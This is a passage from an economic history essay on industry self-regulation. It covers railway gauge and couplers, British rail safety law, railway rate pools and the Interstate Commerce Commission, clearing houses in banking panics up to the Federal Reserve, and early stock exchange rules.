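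This probably overstates how much the cartel mattered. Other regions had given up three incompatible gauges by the early 1880s, and the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio converted without belonging to the cartel. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* attributes the general move to one gauge to growing traffic between regions and increasing cooperation among railways. Gross accepts that the South might have converted eventually without collusion, though perhaps later and piecemeal. The cartel better explains why so many companies converted on the same two days.

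### Why safer couplers spread slowly

In the 1880s, most American freight cars were joined by an iron link and a pin. As two cars came together, a worker stood between them, guided the link into a socket on the other car and dropped in the pin to hold it. A worker who was slow or slipped could lose a hand or be crushed. According to ORHF, a railway heritage group, pins differed from one company to the next. The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who designed and bought cars, standardised the height of the coupling in 1879, but a loaded car could still sit three inches lower than an empty one. Workers slowed the train by climbing along the roofs of the moving cars and turning the brakes by hand.

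McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, writes that people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he was missing. In 1893, coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753, or about one in twenty of those employed.

Inventors had offered railways many automatic couplers. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* suggests that managers tended to put off choosing one because there were so many, and that tight budgets led them to buy cheap cars without safety equipment. In 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association recommended a single type, with hooked jaws that lock when two cars meet. Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes* explains that the association standardised only the coupler's outline, so rival makers could design the rest as they liked and their products would still work together.

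Railways were slow to buy automatic couplers for their freight cars. In 1889 about 95 percent of passenger cars had them, but only about 6 percent of freight cars did. By the time Congress acted in 1893, about a quarter of all railway equipment had them.

Coordination was still part of the difficulty after 1887, even though the design was settled. An automatic coupler is of little use unless the next car has one too. If a quarter of cars have them and trains mix cars at random, only one joint in sixteen has an automatic coupler on both sides. Railways that exchanged cars were also tempted to let one another pay for the couplers. A common deadline would have dealt with much of this, and the industry had recently set one for standard time and another for track gauge.

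Cost also mattered. Fitting new couplers to every freight car in the country must have cost far more than moving southern rails by three inches. But railways would spend heavily when they expected to get the money back. The Louisville & Nashville's share of the cost of the gauge change was 37 percent of its net income for the year. The Cincinnati line spent about 1.6 times what it had been paying each year to transfer cars, so it could recover this in under two years.

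Couplers offered no such return, because most of the cost of an accident fell on the injured worker. Courts often held that workers who stayed in a job knowing its dangers had "assumed the risk" and could not claim damages. This is the best explanation for why no private deadline followed the 1887 recommendation. The contrast between passenger and freight cars fits this explanation, since a passenger train accident could kill customers and make headlines, but it isn't conclusive, because railways had far fewer passenger cars to equip and exchanged them less often. Bartky, too, contrasts couplers and air brakes, which needed a federal law, with gauge, which the industry settled itself.

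### The Safety Appliance Act

Railway unions campaigned for legislation and the companies generally opposed it, mainly because of the cost. But by the mid-1880s several states had passed conflicting safety laws, and some in the industry came to prefer a single federal standard. Congress passed the act in March 1893. It gave railways until 1 January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to cars used in interstate trade, and to put power brakes on enough cars for the engineer to control a train without brakemen. The act set a fine of $100 for each violation and provided that workers injured by illegal equipment no longer assumed the risk, even if they had known about the equipment and stayed in the job.

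Congress left one technical question to the industry, the standard height of couplers on freight cars. The American Railway Association, formerly the General Time Convention, had three months to propose a height, or the ICC would choose one. The association made a proposal and the ICC adopted it that June.

The ICC could also extend the deadlines, and it did so when railways asked for more time. The act did not take full effect until 1 August 1900. By 1910, 99.3 percent of cars had automatic couplers.

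The table gives casualties in coupling accidents per 1,000 trainmen, worked out from McDonald's yearly totals.

| Year | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1897 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 1900 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 1902 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1904 | 1.1 | 14 |
| 1908 | 0.7 | 11 |

The first year's drop probably owes little to the act. A financial panic had hit the economy in 1893, and railways employed about 20,000 fewer trainmen the next year. But the injury rate still fell by about two-thirds between 1894 and 1902, as the new couplers became nearly universal. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since the death rate in 1904 was almost back to its 1894 level. A contemporary trade journal thought better reporting had hidden some of the improvement. That is plausible for crushed fingers but less so for deaths, which were harder to leave out of the records.

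Some of the improvement might have come without a law. The share of freight cars with automatic couplers was already rising quickly between 1889 and 1893. But Congress was debating whether to require the couplers in those years, so a railway buying new cars had reason to expect that it would soon need them anyway.

The act's wording left gaps. Past Paper Hero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co., 196 U.S. 1 (1904)* summarises the case of Johnson, a worker sent to couple a locomotive to a dining car in Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but of types that would not lock together, so Johnson had to go between them and lost a hand. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that the couplers had to work with each other. Congress had already passed a second act in 1903, extending the rules to all cars on interstate lines, including those on local journeys.

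The 1903 act also required power brakes on half the cars in each train, a share the ICC raised to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910. Air brakes depend on a pipe that runs from the engine through every car, so one car without a pipe cuts off the air to every car behind it. American railways had already fitted the Westinghouse automatic air brake to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars by 1880, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*.

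### Britain before and after Armagh

Britain had public railway inspectors long before America had a federal safety law. The Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* dates the first appointment to 1840, when the Board of Trade, a government department, began inspecting new lines. Inspectors also investigated accidents, but once a line was open they could mostly only recommend improvements.

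Two of the inspectors' main recommendations were continuous brakes, which work on every carriage at once, and the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the one ahead has left it. In 1877 the Board of Trade told the companies in a circular that there was no reason for further delay over brakes. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, an MP told the House of Commons in 1889 that 40 percent of vehicles on some lines still had no continuous brakes. By then inspectors had repeated the advice in reports on many hundreds of accidents.

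The MP was speaking six days after a disaster near Armagh in Ireland. According to the inspector's report, reproduced by Sinton Family Trees, a crowded excursion train carrying Sunday school children stalled on a hill, and the crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front part ahead. The train's continuous brakes were not automatic, so disconnecting the carriages released their brakes instead of applying them. The carriages rolled back down the hill into the next train, and about 80 people died. The block system would have kept the second train off that section, but the company, the Great Northern of Ireland, used it on only 23 of its 518 miles, according to a question recorded in Hansard that July.

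Within three months, Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which let the Board of Trade order any company to adopt the block system, fit continuous brakes to passenger trains, and interlock its points and signals so that a signalman could not set them in conflict. The Board could set the deadline and allow exceptions. The brake rule did not cover goods trains, on which only the crew were at risk.

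The Great Northern was slow to change even then. According to Hansard, an MP complained in June 1891 that it had put only 16 more miles on the block system during 1890, out of a total that had grown to 541. It had met the inspectors' requirements for interlocking in 125 of 473 cases. The MP said the company was further behind than any other large railway in the United Kingdom, so these figures show how slowly a reluctant company could move under the act, not how the whole industry responded.

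## Railways: rate agreements and the Interstate Commerce Commission

The southern cartel that organised the gauge change of 1886 existed mainly to fix freight rates. Rate agreements were much harder to keep than an agreement on gauge, because each railway could gain by secretly breaking them. They also raised prices for shippers, who had no part in making them and pressed Congress to ban them.

### Why railways fought over rates

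Many of a railway's costs do not depend on how much it carries. It owes interest on the money it borrowed to lay the track whether its trains run full or empty. In a hypothetical example, carrying one more ton of grain from Chicago to New York costs a railway $2 in fuel and labour, but the railway needs to earn $5 a ton to cover its debts as well. If a rival charges $5, the railway can win the rival's customers at $4.50 and still gain $2.50 on each extra ton. The rival can do the same, and the two may keep cutting until the rate is near $2 and neither can pay its lenders.

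Bankruptcy did not end these price wars. Henry Fink, drawing on more than fifty years in the industry, explained why in *Regulation of Railway Rates on Interstate Freight Traffic* (1905). A bankrupt railway kept running under a receiver and no longer had to pay interest, so its lower costs let it keep cutting rates. Between 1876 and 1889, creditors forced the sale of 448 American railways with 46,700 miles of line. Overbuilding added to the competition. In 1886, two companies built lines about two miles apart across some 200 miles of western Kansas, according to Bunk's *For Tech Giants, a Cautionary Tale from 19th Century Railroads*.

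### How the pools worked

Southern railways' first rate agreements relied on good faith and soon failed. In October 1875, 22 railways and three steamship companies formed the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which gave each company a fixed share of the traffic so that it had less to gain by cutting rates. The public called this arrangement a pool. In December 1878, Albert Fink, who had proposed the association's rules, became chairman of the Joint Executive Committee, a similar cartel in the North made up of the main railways between the Midwest and the East Coast.

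The committee set rates and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. Fink decided any question on which the members were not unanimous. A railway that suspected a rival of undercutting it was supposed to wait for the committee to act before responding. Ellison (2022), in a lecture on the cartel, says that Fink paid people to count the grain cars leaving Chicago. Each car had a railway's name painted on it, so Fink knew how much every member carried. He did not know what shippers had paid, because a railway could charge the official rate and later secretly refund part of it to a favoured customer.

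The pools also had to decide what to do when a railway carried more than its share. Suppose two railways are each entitled to half the traffic, but one carries 60,000 tons and the other 40,000, at $5 a ton. The first has carried 10,000 tons too many. Early agreements let a railway keep an allowance for the cost of carrying the excess. If the allowance was $3 a ton and the real cost $2, the railway still made $10,000 on the excess, and it could use its higher traffic to demand a larger share at the next negotiation. Under a later plan, it had to hand over the full $50,000 it earned on the excess, so it lost the $20,000 it had spent carrying it. Henry Fink reports that this plan worked best.

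### The gain from cheating

Suppose a railway earns 10 in each period by keeping the agreement and 18 in a period when it cheats undetected. Once the others find out, they start a price war in which it earns 2 in every later period. The railway gains 8 now by cheating and loses 8 in every later period. If it values 1 next period at *d* today, the losses are worth 8 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), or 8*d*/(1 − *d*). This is less than 8 whenever *d* is below 0.5, so cheating pays for any railway that values earnings in the next period at less than half of the same earnings today.

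If detection takes two periods, the cheating railway gains 8 in both periods before its losses begin. Cheating is then profitable whenever *d*² is below 0.5, which means *d* below about 0.71, so more railways will be impatient enough to cheat.

A temporary price war also deters cheating less than a permanent one. If cheating is detected after one period and the war lasts only two, cheating is profitable when the discount factor is below about 0.62. The committee's actual price wars lasted about two months on average.

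A healthy railway would be unlikely to value next year's income at half of this year's, but one close to bankruptcy might, because its owners could lose the company before then. *The JEC Revisited* compares the committee, whose members had heavy debts, with a cartel of express companies, whose members were all creditors and which had no breakdowns in the same period. Two cartels are too few to prove that debt caused the committee's breakdowns, but the comparison is consistent with the calculation.

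Secret rebates broke pools because members were slow to detect them. A high car count might mean that a railway was cheating, or only that more shippers wanted its route that week. Even with proof of cheating, a pool could not sue, because courts would not enforce agreements to fix rates. The southern association therefore made members deposit 20 percent of the revenue they were due to divide, so that it already held the money if one of them refused to pay. *The Market That Antitrust Forgot* argues that railway cartels failed because the state would not back their agreements, not because railways were unable to cooperate. According to the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, Albert Fink asked for that backing in 1879, when he told the Senate that a federal commission should oversee legal, enforceable pools.

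### Porter's study of the price wars

Ulen (1979), in *A Critique of Cartel Theory*, summarised the standard theory as holding that cheating inevitably destroys a cartel. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether price wars instead held the Joint Executive Committee together. In a model Porter developed with Edward Green, the members of a cartel cannot see whether the others are cheating. When market conditions suggest cheating, they all cut prices for a while and then return to the agreement. These price wars are costly, but without them every member would cheat.

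Porter had 328 weeks of data, from January 1880 to April 1886, on the official grain rate and the tons shipped. A low rate might reflect weak demand or low costs rather than a price war. Porter used the thawing of the Great Lakes to separate these causes. When the lakes were open, ships carried grain more cheaply than trains and took traffic from the railways. Porter assumed that the thaw affected the railways' rates only by taking this traffic, and that a breakdown of the agreement changed rates without changing how much grain people would ship at a given rate.

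A model in which the railways switched between cooperative pricing and price wars fitted the data much better than a model with only one kind of pricing. Rates averaged about 28 cents per 100 pounds when the railways cooperated and 16 cents during price wars. With other conditions equal, cooperation raised rates by about 72 percent.

Newspapers also reported price wars, but Porter thought the reports were unreliable and estimated the wars' dates from rates and shipments. The table uses counts from *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013).

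| Year | Weeks of price war, from newspapers | Weeks of price war, Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 4 | 11 |
| 1883 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 (16 weeks) | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 82 |

By Porter's estimate, the agreement held for about three-quarters of the period. But the data record official rates, so railways may have given secret rebates in weeks when the agreement appeared to hold.

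Finding two ways of pricing does not show that the price wars were punishments, so Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for what set them off. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic, or after an unexpected change in total demand, but the evidence is weak because there were only eight to eleven wars to study. It also suggests that the punishment was too uncertain to deter cheating. Ellison notes that a railway that cheated could win a good deal of traffic while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points. Ellison also found signs that some railways gave secret discounts.

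Mariuzzo and Walsh trace the rate wars to surprises in the New York grain price. If so, the railways sometimes punished one another when nobody had cheated, as the Green–Porter model predicts. The cartel seems to have policed its members poorly, but well enough to be worthwhile for them. Ulen quotes the railway president John Murray Forbes: "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition."

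### Rules that work for members

A common gauge helped both the railways and their customers, but a rate agreement helped the railways by making customers pay more. The size of the increase is uncertain. Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition* (2022), note that Porter estimated rates in weeks without a price war to be well below the monopoly level, while Ellison estimated them to be close to it.

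The railways replied that pools served the public too. During a price war a merchant could not know what a rival was paying for freight, and large shippers could often demand rebates that small ones never got. Henry Fink quotes Martin Knapp, a federal railway commissioner, who wrote in 1895 that New England had almost no railway competition left, yet rates there had fallen and shippers complained less than those elsewhere.

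Shippers benefited from steady, equal rates, but a pool had no reason to make them low. If Albert Fink had caught every cheat, shippers would have paid something like 28 cents every week. A private body's success in enforcing its rules is therefore no evidence that the rules are good for outsiders.

### The Interstate Commerce Act

Shippers complained most about discrimination. Railways gave rebates to favoured customers. They also often charged more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line, because they faced competition only at the far end. In 1885 a Senate committee toured the main trading cities to hear evidence. Many shippers wanted a ban on pools, while some witnesses wanted pools made legal. The committee recommended neither, but Congress banned pools in the Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887.

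The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required rates to be "reasonable and just" and forbade rebates. It also forbade charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one in the same direction "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Railways had to publish their rates, charge exactly what they published and give ten days' notice of an increase. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, the president appointed the five members of the new Interstate Commerce Commission for six-year terms.

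The ICC could investigate complaints and demand documents, but it had little power to enforce its decisions. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 could keep a boat out of service by withholding its papers, but the ICC had to ask a federal court for an order if a railway ignored it, and the railway could contest the facts and appeal. Under the *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, the commission could set aside an unjust rate but not replace it. A railway that lost a case could therefore try a rate only slightly lower.

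In 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the ICC could not set rates. In another case that year, the Court let railways treat competition at the far end of a line as a difference in "circumstances", which made the rule on short journeys largely ineffective.

A reasonable rate was also hard to define. The same track carries passengers, grain and coal, and no calculation shows how much of its cost each should bear. The ICC admitted in its first annual report that it could not prove that any conclusion on the subject was correct.

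Railway associations kept setting rates jointly after the Interstate Commerce Act banned pools. The southern association also kept allotting freight, because its lawyers advised that the act banned only the sharing of money. The Supreme Court ended joint rate-setting in 1897 and 1898 by applying the Sherman Act, which also limits what AI developers may agree among themselves. Henry Fink argued that railways then merged because they could no longer make agreements. That is plausible, though they had already been merging for decades.

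Congress strengthened the rules in two steps. The Elkins Act of 1903 made railway companies themselves liable for rebates, along with the shippers who took them. Fetter, in *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*, notes that a single shipment below the published rate now violated the law. The pools had never been able to take members to court for undercutting agreed rates, but public prosecutors could now take railways to court for undercutting published ones. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set a maximum rate after a complaint. Its orders took effect unless a court suspended them, so a railway that objected now had to sue.

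### Whom the commission served

Kolko's *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916* (2015, first published 1965) argues that railways encouraged federal regulation and relied on it to solve their economic problems. On this view, the ICC was almost from the start a case of capture, in which firms control the rule-making body meant to govern them. In testimony that supports Kolko's argument, Albert Fink asked for a federal commission and welcomed a ban on rebates.

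But Fink wanted the commission to enforce pools, and Congress banned them. According to the Mises Institute's book, which agrees with Kolko, this ban was the railways' main objection to an earlier version of the bill. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* attributes the law largely to decades of public demand. Other historians emphasise farmers or New York merchants, whose aims differed from the railways' and from each other's.

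Rate changes after 1887 do not settle the dispute, because each side can cite some of them as evidence. Rates fell in some markets for short journeys, as many shippers had hoped, but rose in some markets for long ones, where railways had competed hardest. One would expect this mixture if Congress had given several groups part of what they wanted.

Econlib's *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"* objects that Kolko treated very different commissions as if they were alike. A railway might welcome a commission that only publicised complaints but fight one that could set rates. It might also accept stricter federal rules to escape a different set in every state. Henry Fink's book is an example of the first attitude, calling the 1887 act "a monument of legislative wisdom" but arguing at length against letting the ICC set rates. Congress gave the ICC that power the year after the book was published.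 Kolko's account fits the laws against rebates much better than the ban on pools or the Hepburn Act, because rebates cost the railways money.

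## Banking: clearing houses, panics and the Federal Reserve

Railway pools broke down partly because members could hide their rebates from one another. American banks could watch each other more closely because their customers' cheques all passed through a shared room every business day. Private associations called clearing houses ran these rooms and also did much of the work of a central bank, which the United States lacked for most of the nineteenth century.

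### Netting and inspection

A clearing house lets banks pay only the difference between what they owe and what others owe them. Suppose in one day customers of Bank A write $100 in cheques to customers of Bank B, customers of B write $100 to customers of Bank C, and customers of C write $70 to customers of A. Without a clearing house, porters would carry $270 between the three banks. With a clearing house, A pays in $30, C takes out $30, and B pays nothing.

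This arrangement puts every member at risk from every other. If A fails before paying its $30, C goes short, even though C had not accepted a cheque drawn on A. According to Hoag (2016), in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, clearing houses chose members carefully and sometimes turned away small new banks because of this risk.

Cheques also made it harder for the public to judge banks. Before the Civil War, banks issued their own notes. Dealers bought the notes of doubtful banks at a discount, and newspapers printed the discounts. No dealer could make a living from trading one person's cheques, so the discounts disappeared as cheques replaced notes. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) argues that the clearing banks then took over watching for risk.

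The New York Clearing House, founded in 1853, required members to hold reserves of 25 percent and publish a weekly statement of their condition. Its committee could examine any member and demand securities to cover the member's balances. An examiner for the Minneapolis clearing house thought such inspections were better than the government's, because a clearing house could see when one firm was borrowing heavily from several banks at once.

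A bank that ignored the committee could lose its clearing house membership. One writer in 1903 compared expulsion to closing the bank's doors, since everyone would know what it meant. New York's committee ordered two suspensions and six expulsions in its first six years. Few of the trade associations described earlier could withhold anything as valuable as clearing house membership.

But the inspections protected members better than they informed depositors. In November 1881, after rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank, New York's committee examined it and told the newspapers that it was "entirely sound". Five days later, the committee's minutes recorded a private warning to the bank's officers that they had lent large sums to themselves, that many of the bank's assets were weak, and that disaster would follow unless they reformed its management.

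### How members met a panic

A bank that holds 25 percent of its deposits in reserve cannot pay out the rest immediately. In a panic, many depositors at many banks want cash at the same time, and each bank that calls in loans to raise cash makes it harder for the other banks to get.

In a panic, the New York Clearing House usually began by replacing the weekly statements of individual banks with totals for all members, so that depositors could not identify the weakest bank and run on it, then on the next weakest. In 1873 it withheld the individual statements from late September until early December.

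The clearing house then issued loan certificates, which members could use instead of cash to pay one another. Suppose Bank A still owes $30 at the clearing house but needs its cash for depositors. It pledges securities worth $40 to a committee of bankers and receives $30 in certificates, which go to Bank C. A pays C interest, usually 6 or 7 percent a year, and C can use the certificates to settle its own debts to other members. If A fails and its securities fetch only $20, the surviving members share the $10 loss in proportion to their capital.

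In the worst panics, banks also suspended payments, refusing to exchange deposits for cash. This was illegal, but the authorities did not enforce the law. Customers could still pay each other with certified cheques, which banks honoured only through the clearing house. Anyone who needed banknotes had to buy them at a premium. The premium peaked at about 5 percent, when $100 in cash cost $105 in certified cheques.

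The premium helped end the panics of 1893 and 1907 by making it profitable to import gold. Gold that cost $4.87 in London was worth about $5.06 in certified cheques in New York when the premium was 4 percent. The banks resumed cash payments only after the imports had rebuilt their reserves and the premium had fallen to zero.

In the panic of 1857, New York's banks learned to expand their lending together, so that the resulting cheques largely cancelled each other out. They did not issue loan certificates of this kind until 1860. According to James Cannon's history for the National Monetary Commission, which Congress set up after the 1907 panic, that first issue was $7.4 million, and three issues during the Civil War were each between $11.5 million and $22.6 million. In *Close but not a Central Bank*, Moen and Tallman (2013) compiled New York's figures for later panics from the loan committee's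 minutes.

| Panic | Certificates issued, $ million | Members that borrowed | Peak amount as a share of members' cash reserves | Payments suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 25.8 | 32 of 60 | 64% | Yes |
| 1884 | 24.9 | 20 of 65 | 32% | No |
| 1890 | 16.6 | 24 of 66 | 20% | No |
| 1893 | 41.5 | 38 of 70 | 40% | Yes |
| 1907 | 100.9 | 31 of 56 | 40% | Yes |

Few clearing house members failed during the panics. Gorton and Tallman count two failures in 1884, one in 1890, two in 1907 and none in the other two panics. They leave out some doubtful cases, and the National Bank of the Commonwealth did close as the 1873 panic began, though its creditors lost nothing. The certificates were not the only reason so few members failed, because the clearing house had also picked its members for soundness. In 1890 the U.S. Treasury had already put far more money into the market than the clearing house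 did.

### How united the banks were

Gorton (1985), in *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States*, argued that in a panic the clearing house turned its members into something like a single firm, which insured their deposits. His later work with Tallman develops this idea. Once members shared liability for the certificates, depositors had reason to worry less about which bank was weak and more about whether the whole group was solvent. The premium on cash gave them a public measure of the group's solvency.

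Moen and Tallman found in the lending records that only about half of New York's members took out certificates even in the severe panics, although Cannon had written that before 1907 nearly all did so whenever any bank needed them, partly from patriotism. The National Bank of Commerce, one of the largest, borrowed nothing in 1873. In 1907 the banks that had paid out most through the clearing house tended to borrow most, which suggests that they were meeting their own needs. Hoag adds that the members, not the clearing house, provided the credit. A bank that accepted a certificate was in effect lending to the bank that had taken it out, and received the interest.

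These findings are consistent if the members shared losses but each decided how much to borrow and lend. Eleven of New York's 64 members expanded their lending in 1893 and the other 53 cut theirs, so total lending fell by about a tenth. The clearing house could force a member to accept certificates, and it suspended the Chemical National Bank for refusing them, but it could not make any member borrow. In 1873 members had also pooled their cash reserves, but they never did so again, probably because the banks with plenty of cash saw no reason to subsidise the others.

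### The panic of 1907

By 1907 much of New York's banking had moved outside the clearing house. Trust companies, which had state charters, competed with banks for deposits but held only about 5 percent of their own deposits in cash. According to American Heritage, this let them pay high interest, and their business more than quadrupled between 1898 and 1906. The clearing house offered them membership in 1903, but they did not take it up because their depositors wrote relatively few cheques, which left them little need for clearing.

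Trust companies did matter to the stock market. Brokers borrowed from them in the morning, without security, to buy shares. They then pledged the shares for an overnight loan from a national bank and repaid the trust company by the end of the day. The law barred national banks from making the first loan because it was unsecured.

On 16 October 1907, two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles W. Morse, lost heavily trying to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran on the banks connected with them. The clearing house handled these runs well. Its examiners went into the Mercantile National Bank after closing time on the 17th and declared it solvent around midnight. Nine member banks each put up $200,000 to support the Mercantile, on condition that all its directors resign.

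The next day, news broke that Charles Barney, president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, was an associate of Morse. Depositors began to withdraw their money. The National Bank of Commerce, which cleared Knickerbocker's cheques, lent it cash and on Monday 21 October asked the clearing house for a loan on Knickerbocker's behalf. The clearing house refused because it reserved its resources for members, according to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*.

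Knickerbocker then turned to the banker J. P. Morgan. Morgan had assembled a team of young bankers to find out which troubled trust companies were solvent. The team included Benjamin Strong, later the first head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It spent half a day on Knickerbocker, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016). Strong could not reach a conclusion in that time, and Morgan refused to help. Knickerbocker closed on 22 October after paying out nearly $8 million.

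Runs spread to other trust companies. The Trust Company of America lost $13 million in one day and another $9 million on the 24th. Morgan changed course and organised loans to it, as did several large banks. The Treasury placed $25 million in New York, later raising the total to $35 million, and most of it went to help trust companies. With the trust companies short of cash, the interest rate on overnight loans to brokers jumped from 9.5 percent to 70 percent on the day Knickerbocker closed, and to 100 percent two days later. Morgan collected cash from banks and industrial firms and had it delivered to the New York Stock Exchange to keep trading going.

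The clearing house did not issue loan certificates until Saturday 26 October, and its members suspended payments the same day. Morgan had feared that depositors would take the certificates as a sign of weakness. O. M. W. Sprague, who wrote a history of these crises in 1910, thought an earlier issue would have made suspension unnecessary and considered the refusal to help Knickerbocker a serious mistake. Knickerbocker reopened in March 1908 with $2.4 million of new capital. Investors evidently thought it worth saving, but it may still have been insolvent in October.

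American industrial output fell by 17 percent in 1908 and real national product by 12 percent. The economy was already in recession before the panic, so the panic cannot account for the whole fall. Firms that depended on trust companies for finance did relatively badly, which is better evidence that the panic itself did damage. Economists disagree about how bad the slump was. Moen and Tallman (1999) called the loss of output milder than in other panics of the period, but in a later essay they ranked only the Great Depression as worse. The economy recovered in little more than a year.

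### Coverage, money and outside losses

The clearing house's most obvious weakness in 1907 was its limited coverage. It could inspect the Mercantile on the night of a run and replace its directors, but it had no such power over Knickerbocker, a trust company. Between August and December, New York's trust companies lost over 36 percent of their deposits, while deposits at the city's national banks rose.

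Admitting the trust companies would not have created more cash. New York's certificates could settle debts only between members, and the clearing house fined banks that used them for anything else. A bank that borrowed certificates could keep its own cash for depositors, but the bank that accepted them received less cash as a result. Clearing houses in some other cities printed notes for the public, though these were probably illegal or at least taxable. With more members drawing on the same reserves, New York's banks might have had to suspend payments anyway.

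Members also had little reason to consider losses that fell on other people. In an invented example, lending to a trust company would cost members $2 million on average, while its closure would cost them $1 million and everyone else $10 million. The members would refuse to lend, although the loan would save $9 million overall. Adding members and cash would change this only if the new members were the ones who stood to lose the $10 million. Suspension had the same fault. It protected the banks' reserves, but ordinary depositors could not get cash, even while the big New York banks kept sending it to banks in the interior.

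### What the Federal Reserve took over

Moen and Tallman argue that the Panic of 1907 changed the minds of New York's leading bankers about a central bank because it began among institutions they did not control. EBSCO's *Panic of 1907* notes that people credited Morgan's rescue with restoring stability, but that it also raised concern about so much financial power in private hands.

Congress first tried to give the private method legal backing. Under the Aldrich–Vreeland Act of 1908, groups of national banks could issue emergency banknotes with the Treasury's approval and share liability for them. Banks used these notes heavily when war broke out in Europe in 1914, and the country avoided a general suspension of payments.

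By then Congress had passed the Federal Reserve Act of December 1913, which set up regional Reserve Banks. These could lend to member banks against good commercial loans and issue new currency to do so, on a scale the clearing houses had never been able to match. Member banks owned the Reserve Banks' shares and elected six of each one's nine directors, but a public board in Washington supervised them and, unlike the clearing house committees, had a duty to the wider economy.

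Private clearing houses continued to exchange cheques within their cities and set their own rules for members. The Reserve Banks held the reserves that members settled payments with, and built up a service for clearing cheques between cities.

The act did less about coverage, because national banks had to join the Federal Reserve System but state banks and trust companies could stay out, and most did. The same gap reappeared a century later. Moen and Tallman compare the trust companies of 1907 with the investment banks of 2008, which had no direct access to the Federal Reserve's loans when their lenders withdrew funding.

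### The case for private banking

Defenders of private banking blame American law for the panics. National banks could not open branches, and many states limited their own banks to a single office. These unit-banking laws left the country with thousands of small banks, each dependent on local farms and businesses. The law also let small banks count deposits in New York banks as reserves, and they kept much of their reserves there. In 1907 the members of the New York Clearing House owed other banks a net $309 million, against cash reserves of $219 million, so a scare in the countryside could quickly drain their cash.

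This explains the panic of 1893, which began in the interior, better than the panic of 1907, which began with trust companies in Manhattan. But law also contributed to the 1907 panic, because the ban on unsecured lending by national banks helped give trust companies their role in the stock market.

The Cato Institute also argues that private lenders were more careful than the Federal Reserve has been. In 1884 the clearing house lent to the Metropolitan National Bank, which held deposits for many other banks, only after examiners had found enough good assets. The institute contrasts this with the Federal Reserve's later rescues of large insolvent firms. Metropolitan borrowed over $7 million in certificates and lost most of its deposits within weeks, but it stayed open until November and then closed in an orderly way. Clearing house members were careful because their own money was at stake,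 which also gave them a reason to refuse Knickerbocker.

Private systems sometimes did better under other laws. Before the Civil War, the Suffolk Bank of Boston cleared banknotes for much of New England. Carolina Journal calls it a quasi-central bank but accepts that it could not control the money supply. Canada is a stronger example. It had a few large banks with branches across the country and no central bank until 1935. None of its banks failed in the 1930s, while about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Canada's success was not purely private, because its government had been able to lend to banks since 1914. Its economy also shrank about as much as America's. But the comparison is good evidence that branches made banks safer.

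The American failures also reflect badly on the Federal Reserve, which could lend and create money but did too little of either. Banks now expected the Reserve Banks to act, so they did not suspend payments early in the crisis as they had in 1907. But the clearing houses probably could not have saved most of the banks that failed, which were largely small, outside the main cities and beyond the reach of the big clearing houses. Many had not joined the Federal Reserve either. Federal deposit insurance, which Congress created in 1933, covered many banks of this kind. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, though by then the weakest had already closed and the economy was recovering.

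## Securities: stock exchanges, brokers' associations and the SEC

The New York Stock Exchange disciplined brokers much as clearing houses disciplined banks, by threatening to expel them. After the crash of 1929, Congress put the exchanges under a public supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but left them in charge of their members. Congress soon extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges.

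### The exchange as a club

In 1791, stock traders in New York agreed on fourteen rules and promised not to deal with anyone who broke them. The federal appeals court ruling in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) recounts this agreement and a second one in 1792 that regulated commissions. In 1817 the city's brokers founded what became the New York Stock Exchange. Its constitution set minimum commissions, criteria for membership and rules for trading.

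Irwin, Lane and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Regulation of the American Retail Securities Markets*, write that the exchange expected strict admission to make punishment unnecessary. When members had a dispute, a panel of other members settled it. The exchange could suspend or expel a member who broke a sales contract. In 1888 New York's highest court called the exchange a "business club", which left it free to discipline members as it saw fit. The exchange also set standards for the companies whose shares it listed.

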